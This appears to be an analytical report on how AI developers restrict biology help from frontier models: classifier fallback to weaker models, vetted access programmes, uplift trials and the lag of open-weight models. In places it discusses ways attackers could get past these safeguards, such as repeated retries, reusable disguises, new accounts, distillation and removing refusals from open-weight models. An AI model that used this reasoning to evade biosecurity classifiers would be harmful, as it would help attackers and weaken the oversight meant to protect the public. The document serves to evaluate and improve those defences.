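Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%. The terms in square brackets are 0.0475 and 0.09, the squared difference is 0.0025, and n is about 430. A trial would therefore need about 860 people in total to have a good chance of detecting the effect. In the same format as the eight-week laboratory trial, it would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time.

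| Success in the lower group | Success in the higher group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | About 70 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 7% | 12% | About 540 |
| 9% | 12% | About 1,630 |

The third row uses the illustrative probabilities from the earlier fallback example, and the fourth uses the same example with a better fallback model. The better the fallback model, the harder it is to show that moving people to it helps.

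Hong and colleagues had about enough people for the top row. They had planned the size of the trial expecting far more novices to succeed, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. Based on the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence. A difference between two tiers would usually be smaller than that, so they would probably have missed it.

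Trials that grade each participant's work need fewer people than trials that count successes, because a score gives more information than a yes or no. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, as they may have had in the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trial, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 23 people per group, and detecting a five-point gap takes about 90. With eight to ten people per group, Anthropic's trial could detect the large gap between those two models, but a trial of that size would probably miss a gap as small as those between its recent models on many automated tests.

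A developer could get more data from the same number of people by having each of them use both tiers on different tasks, as the ten novices did with models and the internet. It could also record how far people get, as well as whether they finish. These changes would make a trial of tiers affordable, but it would still measure intermediate progress rather than complete successes, which are closer to what matters and which existing trials measure worst.

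### Experts and attackers

Participants in these trials were volunteers or hired people working set hours, and Hong and colleagues forbade theirs to study the tasks at home. An attacker could work for months, recruit others and keep trying after the trial would have ended. The extra time could make a weak model more useful, because the attacker could discover its errors, but it would also help someone who had only the internet. Attackers also have to obtain materials and avoid attention, whereas the laboratory trial supplied the equipment and reagents. The trials could therefore understate or overstate the real uplift, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this.

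Expertise also seems to affect how much a model helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In its June 2026 trial of chemical weapons planning, Anthropic also found that people with more expertise gained more from the model. Seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. The model group did significantly better, but a control group of three is very small.

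Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded nearly the opposite, that the model helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. I find the warning persuasive, because an expert who notices a model's mistakes will rate it lower than a beginner who doesn't, even if the expert gets more out of it. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but hardly any participants had much experience.

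If skilled users do gain more from a model, they also stand to lose more when a developer moves them to a weaker one. That would support using fallback against expert teams in particular, but trials have studied these teams least.

Most of the evidence about the Mythos models comes from expert red-teaming. More than a dozen specialists rated Mythos Preview on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, and their median score was 2, the same as biology experts later gave Mythos 5.1. Two biology experts rated Mythos Preview as useful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. When Anthropic repeated the trial with Mythos 5, two biology experts again rated the model at that level or above. Deloitte's panel found Mythos 5 better overall than Mythos Preview, with improved realism and self-criticism. A five-point scale may be too coarse to separate neighbouring models. Some experts who had tested both Opus 4.6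 and Mythos Preview noticed improvements in the newer model, and two of them raised their feasibility scores for the same scenario.

Red-teaming has no control group, so an expert who says a model saved weeks of reading is estimating how the work would have gone without it. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core sequence. Both predictions were too high, and the large benefit the panel had expected from models didn't appear.

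Red-teaming is better at finding specific weaknesses, such as Mythos 5's tendency to carry out plans even after finding flaws in them. Mythos Preview tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work.

In a June trial by Anthropic, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. No team worked without the model or with a weaker one, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the plans would have been otherwise.

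The exercise in which non-specialist biologists using Mythos 5 did better than specialists had the same limitation. Only six two-person teams, three of specialists and three of non-specialists, designed a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

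The model may have removed the specialists' advantage, but if chance alone had ranked the six teams, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Anthropic also didn't run the exercise without the model, so it didn't measure that advantage. And two people working for 16 hours on a beneficial problem are very different from a state programme with laboratories and years to work.

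Anthropic has published no such results for Opus 5. Repeating the exercise with new teams using that model would make it more useful for judging fallback. Six more teams wouldn't settle how much weaker Opus 5 is, but if non-specialists did as well with it as with Mythos 5, it would be hard to argue that falling back to Opus 5 holds back an expert team.

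## What an attacker could use instead: open-weight models and specialised biological tools

Moving attackers from Fable 5 to Opus 5 achieves little if they can download something as useful as Fable 5, even if Opus 5 gives much less help. Open-weight models are the obvious candidates, and the better they get at biology, the less a developer gains by withholding its own model.

### How far open-weight models trail in general

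Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about the same number of points.

The index measures general ability, not biology specifically. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, as of October, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

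Other estimates of the general lag are longer. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites outside data for a gap of four to eight months.

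The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results could overstate the gap, because some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor setup makes a model look worse than it is.

An attacker may also have to use a model that is further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. Someone who wanted to keep a weapons project off other people's servers would probably need a smaller model. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

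### Biology results for open-weight models

Recent government tests of open-weight models, such as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), have concentrated on hacking. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a rough comparison with a fallback model. GLM-5.2 came out a week after Fable 5, when blocked biology questions still went to Opus 4.8.

GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and FrontierScience, which has olympiad problems, both mix biology with chemistry and physics. PortBench is a software test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI switched off the Claude models' classifiers for these tests. Scores in the table are percentages.

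| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 matched the fallback model on GPQA Diamond, but so did nearly every other model CAISI tested, so that result doesn't help distinguish them. On FrontierScience, it scored five points below Opus 4.8. Each of those scores has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Neither test reports biology separately, and a model could get the same total by doing better in physics and worse in biology.

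The software results are a reason to doubt the near-tie. On a well-known public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8. On PortBench, whose tasks no developer could have trained on, it was 19 points behind. If science tests show the same pattern, GLM-5.2's public scores overstate how close it is to the fallback model.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail. The model answered more often than the US models but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't grade the answers for accuracy, and a detailed wrong answer wouldn't help an attacker much.

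Another evaluation, by the non-profit SaferAI, did cover ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, is slightly newer than Opus 4.7 and scored about the same on virology questions, so GLM-5.2 was probably somewhat weaker than Opus 4.8. Opus 5, the current fallback, is much better at those questions.

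SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch's index, so it is the natural source for estimating how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. But refusals lower a model's score, and some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards. The index would therefore understate the lag when a closed model refuses questions that an open-weight model answers. A fair estimate would need scores from closed models with their safeguards off, because the developer is trying to withhold the abilities that those scores would measure.

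Closed and open-weight models differ much more clearly in their safeguards than in their ability. SecureBio ran BioTIER, its refusal test, on 52 models. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of the dangerous questions, and the best open-weight model refused less than half. The test has 542 questions, including 149 that a model should refuse to answer for the public but answer for verified researchers. An open-weight model can't make that distinction, because nobody checks who is running it. Users can also remove its refusals, so even a perfect score would offer little protection.

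### What has changed since gpt-oss

In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI considered how much they would add to what other open-weight models could already do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concluded that the release might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b also scored lower than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High capability threshold.

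Open-weight models have probably passed o3 since then, at least in general ability. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That is also slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI treated as High in biology. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but OpenAI's reassuring result about gpt-oss clearly doesn't apply to the open-weight models of 2026.

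These scores can't establish that Kimi K2.6 belongs in the High class. Epoch scores an open-weight Alibaba model from July 2025 at 145.8 and Opus 4, which Anthropic released two months earlier with ASL-3 protections, at 143.4. Taken literally, these scores would mean that Opus 4's protections were nearly pointless by the end of July. More likely, the gap is noise or the index misses much of what worried Anthropic.

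OpenAI's method also becomes less reassuring when it is applied to many releases in turn. If every developer asks only whether its own release adds much to what people can already download, a series of releases can each pass the test even though together they add a lot. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses for its High class.

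### Closed models from other companies

An attacker could use another company's closed model, if it will answer, instead of waiting for an open-weight one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's model a score of about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test with OpenAI's biology filters off. Anthropic reported 56% for Mythos 5 and 47% for Opus 4.8 on the same test. After OpenAI released its model to a limited group, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk questions, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

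Someone Fable refuses might therefore do better with a rival company's model than with Opus 4.8. The rival's safeguards can also change without notice. SecureBio found that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% over about three months, while refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell. Still, the developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban accounts and tighten its filters later, none of which is possible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

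### Specialised biological tools

A ranking by general ability leaves out specialised biological models almost entirely. These models learn from protein structures or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and each does a narrow job, such as predicting how a protein folds or designing one that binds to a target. Such a tool can outperform a far larger chatbot at its own job, but it would score very low on a general index because it can't answer questions about history or write software.

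Chatbots sometimes outperform specialised biological tools, as Claude models did against a protein model on the viral-shell test. Models have to be ranked task by task, and an attacker can pick the best tool for each one.

Free alternatives to specialised tools also appear quickly. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, reports that Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, came out six months after it. In other cases there is no lag, because the developers of a leading tool release it for free. The scan's spring 2026 edition reports the open-source release of RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool that runs about ten times faster than its predecessor.

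These tools have been too hard for most novices to use. RAND notes that they generally require specialised expertise, and that agents built on language models may erode this barrier. The protein-binder campaign described earlier supports RAND's concern, because Claude ran the design software largely unaided and Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview. When two models use the same free tool, it does much of the difficult work for both, so moving a user to the weaker model reduces what they can do by less than it would without the tool.

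Withholding a tool may not keep it from people either, if its developers have published how it works. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol scientific papers describing biological AI tools and asked it to rebuild the tools. On average, the rebuilt versions recovered 82% of the published performance. Some may have failed completely, and for some purposes the missing 18% may be the part that matters. But a general model with this ability can produce a rough copy of a tool from a paper. A developer deciding whether to release a general model therefore has to consider the tools it could build as well as the information it could provide.

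Developers of open biological tools have fewer safeguards available. They can't put a classifier in front of a model that runs on someone else's computer, so they mostly try to keep hazardous data out of training. Wei et al. (2025) say it is unclear how well this works, particularly against someone determined enough to train the model further. Some companies instead sell biological design through a website and keep the weights private. This is close to what Anthropic does with Mythos, and NTI points out that limited access makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the models can do.

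### Distillation

Open-weight developers can shorten the lag by learning from the closed models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. It worries that someone could release a copy with nearly the same abilities but without appropriate safeguards.

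Distillation threatens tiered access because it can make some of Fable's abilities available to people who have never used Fable. If someone gets past a classifier, Anthropic can close the account and fix the classifier, but it can do neither when someone uses a downloaded rival model trained on Fable's outputs. In the earlier formula, distillation raises S, the attacker's chance of success with the best outside source.

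Anthropic also uses fallback against distillation. At launch, when Fable's classifiers flagged a request as part of a distillation attempt, Opus 4.8 answered it, so the copier got a weaker model's answers to train on. These requests are hard to spot because they don't need to be about anything dangerous. For example, someone could train a competing model on the answers to a million harmless algebra questions.

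Someone copying Fable gets little of its restricted biology directly, because the biology classifier blocks it. They can still copy Fable's general skill at reasoning and long projects, and get biology from textbooks and papers. The copied model might then work out some of what Fable would have refused to tell them. Anthropic's August update probably also made ordinary biology easier to collect from Fable, since it let Fable answer many more questions.

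It is unclear how much of the catching-up comes from distillation. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at Graphistry, a software company, raise the possibility that Z.ai illegally trained GLM-5.2 on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They had found the model on par with leading US models at cybersecurity investigations. They offered no proof of illegal training, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. CAISI's results suggest that any copying of Opus 4.8 was incomplete, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8.

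How long withholding a model can work depends partly on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, better defences against it would lengthen their lag. If they would have made the same progress without it, Anthropic could stop every distillation attempt and still be only months ahead.

### What a few months are worth

A short lead can be valuable if defenders use it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* gives an example from cybersecurity. Anthropic let selected companies and government agencies use Mythos Preview before any broader release, giving them time to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

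Biology has no close equivalent to a software patch. Vaccines, disease detection and controls on materials usually take much longer than four months to put in place. In February 2026, for example, two US senators introduced a bill on screening DNA orders. If a dangerous closed model had appeared that day, a four-month lag would have ended in June. Such a short lag helps most when defences are nearly ready, or when a developer can use the time to improve its safeguards.

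SecureBio is more pessimistic in its work on BioTIER. It argues that, with closed models only about four months ahead, even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. The argument depends heavily on that condition. The four-month lead refers to general ability, and an open-weight model with good general ability can still be too weak at the specific step where a particular attacker is stuck.

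For known weapons, though, the pessimistic view looks right, or soon will be. UK AISI reports that leading models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. Once an open-weight model can give a novice the help they need, withholding later models can't remove that help.

A team working on a novel weapon, by contrast, benefits from each advance at the frontier. If developers withhold every new model from such teams, the teams stay months behind for as long as open-weight models lag the frontier. Each new model renews the delay, so it continues past the first four months. The delay is most useful if defences improve faster than open-weight models do.

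Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* summarises a survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. In this second-hand account, experts estimated the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with more capable AI. The wiki also describes a consensus that safeguards could bring the risk nearly back to the baseline.

If those numbers are right, more capable AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk a year. Delaying it by four months would avoid 0.4 points, and by eight months 0.8 points, assuming that attackers get none of the extra help in the meantime. Reducing the risk of an epidemic by even 0.4 points would justify a lot of inconvenience to researchers. But a delay avoids that risk only once per jump in capability, whereas safeguards that kept the risk near its baseline would avoid almost 1.2 points every year.

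All of these forecasts are guesses about events with very little precedent. A similar panel badly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial and how much the models would help them. The forecast reduction also depends on safeguards that reach the attacker. Safeguards on a closed model don't affect someone using an open-weight one, but DNA screening still applies whichever model they used, if they have to order DNA from a supplier that screens.

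## What deployed systems show about fallback and vetted access

Safeguards on a closed model affect only the people who use it. Anthropic has run classifiers on every request to Fable since June 2026 and has published some of the results. These mostly concern harmless users who got the weaker model, and outsiders have learned much less about anyone who meant harm.

### What happens to a request

Anthropic checks everything Fable 5.1 reads, including files, web search results, content from connected apps and the model's memory. Checking only the user's typed message would miss dangerous material in those other sources. But if a scientist asks for a summary of a folder of papers and one is about virology, the classifier may stop Fable from answering, even if the scientist never mentioned viruses and hasn't opened that paper.

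Anthropic gives virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples of subjects that trigger the biology classifier on Fable. It aims the classifier at "a large fraction" of dual-use requests, not all of them. Its examples for Opus 5.5 are the same except that they omit drug design. Because these are only examples, the omission may mean nothing.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes how the check works on Opus 5. On every request, a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a second model, which Anthropic trained to judge both the request and the answer. This description comes from a discussion of cybersecurity, so Fable's biology check may work differently.

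Two stages take less compute than running the second model on every request, and they reduce false positives. In a hypothetical example, if the probe flags 10% of harmless requests and the second model confirms 5% of those, the system wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless requests. But the system misses a harmful request if either stage misses it. If the probe catches 98% of harmful requests and the second model catches 97% of what it receives, together they catch about 95%.

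After a fallback, the scientist can switch back from Opus 5 to Fable, but the flagged paper stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. In a long project, one flagged item can therefore leave the weaker model doing work unrelated to biology. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises research teams to record the exact model, the time and any fallback. Without that record, a team that repeats an analysis could get a different result without realising that a different model had produced it.

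On the API, developers have to opt in to fallback and configure it. Until they do, a blocked request returns HTTP 200, the standard success code, along with a stop reason. A program that checks only the success code could mistake a blocked request for a completed one. In an automated analysis of thousands of records, a researcher might not notice the missing answers for some time.

#### Who pays for a blocked request

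If the biology classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the customer still pays for it, although cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point are free. Anthropic says it charges for biology blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. If Opus then answers the request, the customer also pays for the answer at Opus rates, but Anthropic gives a credit towards the cost of Opus reprocessing the earlier conversation.

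Charging for blocked requests probably won't deter a small attack. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. If Anthropic charges only for the input, a blocked 500-token question costs half a cent, and someone could send 10,000 for $50. A researcher who attaches 100,000 tokens of papers would pay $1 per block, before any discount for text already processed. This researcher could be blocked often despite the low false-positive rate, because Anthropic counts a block on dual-use research as correct.

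### The current biology routes

Fable and Opus 5.5 both pass flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic reports this fallback for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports it for Fable 5.2.

| Model the user chose | What happens to a dual-use biology request that Fable's classifier would flag |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 answers |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 5 answers, according to Help Net Security |
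| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 answers, because it has no biology fallback |
| Mythos 5.2, through the life sciences programme | Mythos 5.2 answers, with looser biology safeguards |

In every row except the last, Opus 5's narrower safeguards can still block the request. If they do, the user can edit the message and try again, but Anthropic doesn't pass a biology question down to a third model.

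Sending all blocked requests to Opus 5 makes the system consistent, since an ordinary user gains nothing by trying the same blocked question on Fable and then on Opus 5.5. But it also means that a weakness in Opus 5's narrow safeguards would affect blocked requests from four other models as well as requests from everyone who chose Opus 5 directly. Anthropic gave Opus 5 these lighter safeguards because it judged the model less capable of long research projects, so a mistake in that judgment would affect the same users.

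### How Anthropic sets the boundary

Anthropic calls the classifier's written rules a constitution. Before the August 2026 update, it rewrote them to describe permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and tested whether it still flagged harmful and dual-use content.

Anthropic describes the boundary using four kinds of requests: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to the line, and clearly harmless. The classifier is supposed to block the first two kinds. It also blocks some of the very likely harmless requests as a safety margin, in case it has misjudged them. The August update narrowed this margin.

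A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold at which the classifier flags a request, but this also lets more harmful requests through unless none of them scored near the threshold. The developer can also make the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which needn't let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says its classifier improved in this way, which allowed the company to move the threshold. That is plausible given how much of the classifier it rebuilt, but confirming it would require running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and comparing how many each missed.

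Anthropic introduced the new boundary in its own apps and platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. In the meantime, the same question sent to the same model could get an answer from Fable or Opus, depending on where the customer had bought access.

### The record since June

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. The launch still drew an immediate backlash.

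Both can be true, because the 5% is an average over all sessions. Suppose 4% of sessions involve biology and nearly all of those end in a fallback. The average would stay below 5%, but people who use Fable for biology would almost never get an answer from it. Anthropic has said it blocked almost all biology queries at launch, so something like this must have happened. The fallback rate in biology sessions would be a much more useful measure of the burden on researchers than the rate in all sessions.

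Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, was one of the critics. He parodied the model's answers as "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you," according to pharmaphorum. Others complained that the blocked questions were basic, and the August announcement supports them. Anthropic said that users would now see far fewer fallbacks when they asked the model to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology. This suggests that a patient's question about a blood test could have triggered the biological weapons safeguard before the change.

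Anthropic's plan to downgrade some requests without telling the user angered researchers most. Wired reported that the company had dropped the plan and would alert users whose requests it rerouted.

Anthropic was right to stop hiding the switch to a weaker model, especially since it can look for repeated probing in other ways. Secrecy does have some security value. A visible notice shows malicious users which requests triggered the switch, and they can use that to look for ones that don't. If they don't know about the switch, they may also trust the weaker model's mistakes. But harmless users would trust those mistakes too, and there are vastly more of them. A scientist could publish a result from the wrong model, or abandon a good idea because Fable had apparently failed to develop it. A determined attacker might also notice the drop in quality, at least on tasks where the two models differ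 enough for the fallback to matter.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by 85% in Anthropic's own tests, but it probably didn't help all users equally. If the remaining 15% came mostly from virologists and drug designers, the update did very little for them while almost eliminating fallbacks for patients and students. Anthropic still didn't recommend Fable for professional biology research after the update, which is consistent with this explanation.

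The current fallback rate also can't be calculated from these two figures, because the 5% includes cybersecurity and other subjects, while the 85% reduction applies only to biology. The update would have cut the total to about 2.45% if biology caused three of the original five percentage points, but only to 4.15% if it caused one.

### The missing number

Anthropic's August announcement does not report r, the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. The safety benefit of fallback is proportional to r. Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

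The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches harmful requests, because they are too rare to affect it. Suppose users send a million biology requests, ten of them harmful. The old classifier blocks 200,000 requests, including nine of the harmful ones, and the new classifier blocks 30,000. Anthropic would report the same 85% reduction whether the new classifier caught nine of the harmful requests or only five.

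To measure the missed rate, a developer must have experts write harmful requests, including disguised ones, and count how many get through. Even if the classifier stops all 300 requests in a test, the true missed rate could be as high as 1%, at a 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to requests similar to those in the test, and real attackers may think of disguises that the experts didn't.

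Publishing a list of the requests that got through would be dangerous, and even a breakdown by subject could show attackers where to concentrate. A single overall rate, with a description of who wrote the test requests and how hard they tried, would reveal much less. Anthropic could also let an outside evaluator check the rate without publishing the test.

#### One request or a whole project

The share of single harmful requests that the classifier misses wouldn't be enough to show how well fallback stops an attacker, because attackers can keep trying. If the classifier misses 5% and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer from Fable.

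However, one answer is rarely enough for a weapons project. An attacker who needed 20 separate answers would have to send about 400 requests on average, and the classifier would block about 380 of them. Ordinary use is unlikely to produce that pattern, so Anthropic would have a good chance of noticing the account. But the attempts wouldn't really be independent, because someone who found a disguise that worked could reuse it and have far fewer requests blocked.

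How Anthropic treats an account after a block may therefore matter as much as the block itself. Anthropic says its safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 use "account trust signals", but it doesn't list them. A developer could use such signals to be stricter with a new account that has triggered the classifier many times than with an old one that has triggered it once.

The record also doesn't show what happens after a fallback. When Opus 5 receives a blocked question, it can answer in full, answer in part or block the question as well. Judging whether the fallback is safe and useful requires knowing how often each happens with harmful and harmless requests. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show how much help users got in the fallbacks that remained. Anthropic could measure this on a sample of them.

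### What OpenAI and Google do instead

OpenAI's published approach to dual-use biology is to have the model give safe, high-level answers, backed by biology filters. A system that falls back to a weaker model lets a harmful request through when its classifier misses it. OpenAI's approach can also fail when the model misjudges how much detail is safe, though the filters may still catch the answer.

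The two approaches also treat legitimate scientists differently. After a fallback, the scientist gets as much detail as Opus 5 can and will give, with a label naming the model. A high-level answer from a stronger model may be more accurate but leave out the part the scientist needed. The scientist may also find it hard to tell whether the model withheld something or had nothing to add. OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about how often its safeguards affect ordinary biology users, so nobody can say which approach frustrates more of them.

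The best outside evidence on Google's Gemini concerns refusals. SecureBio recorded a rise in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals, which shows that Google can tighten its safeguards without replacing the model. A refusal gives a malicious user less help than a fallback to a weaker model does, provided the user can't ask another Google model instead. It also gives students less help, and Google's planned access for a British government laboratory won't help them.

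Account restrictions can supplement any of these approaches. In its vetted biology programme, OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end a customer's access without a refund, ask for more documents or impose new limits. Such restrictions work best against customers, such as universities, that would lose a valuable research tool. A person using a false name may only have to open another account.

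### The scientists whom Anthropic blocked

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found apparent weapons-related use of its models. News reports described this differently. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story, refers to examples in which Anthropic's systems could have been used toward developing biological weapons. According to Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*, Anthropic had stopped multiple scientists "who were using its AI models to create potential biological weapons".

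Engadget says people were actually doing what Reuters describes only as a possible use. Engadget's article mostly summarizes the Reuters one, and CBS News also used the more cautious wording, so Engadget probably overstates what Anthropic knew.

Business Standard adds that the announcement met some scepticism, without naming the sceptics. There are good reasons for doubt. Someone developing a vaccine could ask most of the questions a weapons scientist would, and only Anthropic has seen the conversations. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it monitors them carefully, because at the time it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for slower AI development. None of this makes the account false, but an outside reviewer could read the conversations and judge how strong the evidence of intent was, without Anthropic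 having to publish anything dangerous.

Neither article names the models involved, so the cases are hard to use as evidence about fallback. If the scientists got past Fable's classifier, the cases would show that the broad safeguard has gaps. If they were using an Opus model, the cases would show that people seek this kind of help from the model Anthropic treats as safer. If they were using a model from before June, the cases would not be evidence about Fable's safeguards.

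Anthropic's announcement shows that the company has identified and stopped particular users, as well as blocking single requests. We don't know how many others tried the same thing and went unnoticed, so we can't tell whether Anthropic catches most of them or very few.

The cases also complicate the idea of trusting scientists more than other users, because vetting programmes are meant to admit scientists with real posts and plausible projects.

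### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic has since begun taking applications. The programme is for organisations that do legitimate life sciences research, and gives them access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development.

The word "internal" could prove important. A drug company working on its own medicines clearly qualifies, but a software company that wants to build a biology assistant for hundreds of other laboratories may not. Anthropic would have vetted the software company but not the people asking the questions, which is a good reason to exclude it.

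OpenAI takes separate applications for its mainline models and for GPT-Rosalind, so a laboratory that only wants fewer unnecessary refusals can get that without access to the strongest tool. Anthropic could do the same within its single programme by approving some laboratories for Opus but not Mythos. Another OpenAI programme offers a less restricted version of its services only to select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI says it considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

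The table compares Anthropic's programme with OpenAI's programme for mainline models, whose terms OpenAI has published in most detail.

| | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations doing legitimate life sciences research | Organisations whose biology work fits their institutional mission |
| Models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with looser biology safeguards | Mainline models |
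| Permitted use | Internal research and development | Uses described in the approved application |
| Checks after approval | For Mythos, 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring by default | A named person at the customer oversees access, and OpenAI can ask for more documents |

#### Duties and monitoring

OpenAI puts much of the work of preventing misuse on the customer. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and authority to act for the organisation. The form covers misconduct policies, ways to report wrongdoing, and controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. It also calls for a named person to watch for insider threats. The customer must report any suspected misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms to OpenAI within 24 hours.

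These duties fit the September cases well. An employer can see things an AI developer can't, such as whether a scientist's questions relate to their job. But if the organisation itself is the problem, as with a state weapons programme operating behind a respectable institute, internal controls are useless because the people running them are part of the scheme. OpenAI then has to rely on its own checks before approval and whatever it can observe afterwards.

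OpenAI's terms apply for as long as the customer uses the programme, and the customer has to report changes to anything in its application. This saves a well-run laboratory from reapplying every year, but OpenAI relies on the customer to disclose changes in its work or staff. A fixed term would require both to review the application again when the term ended.

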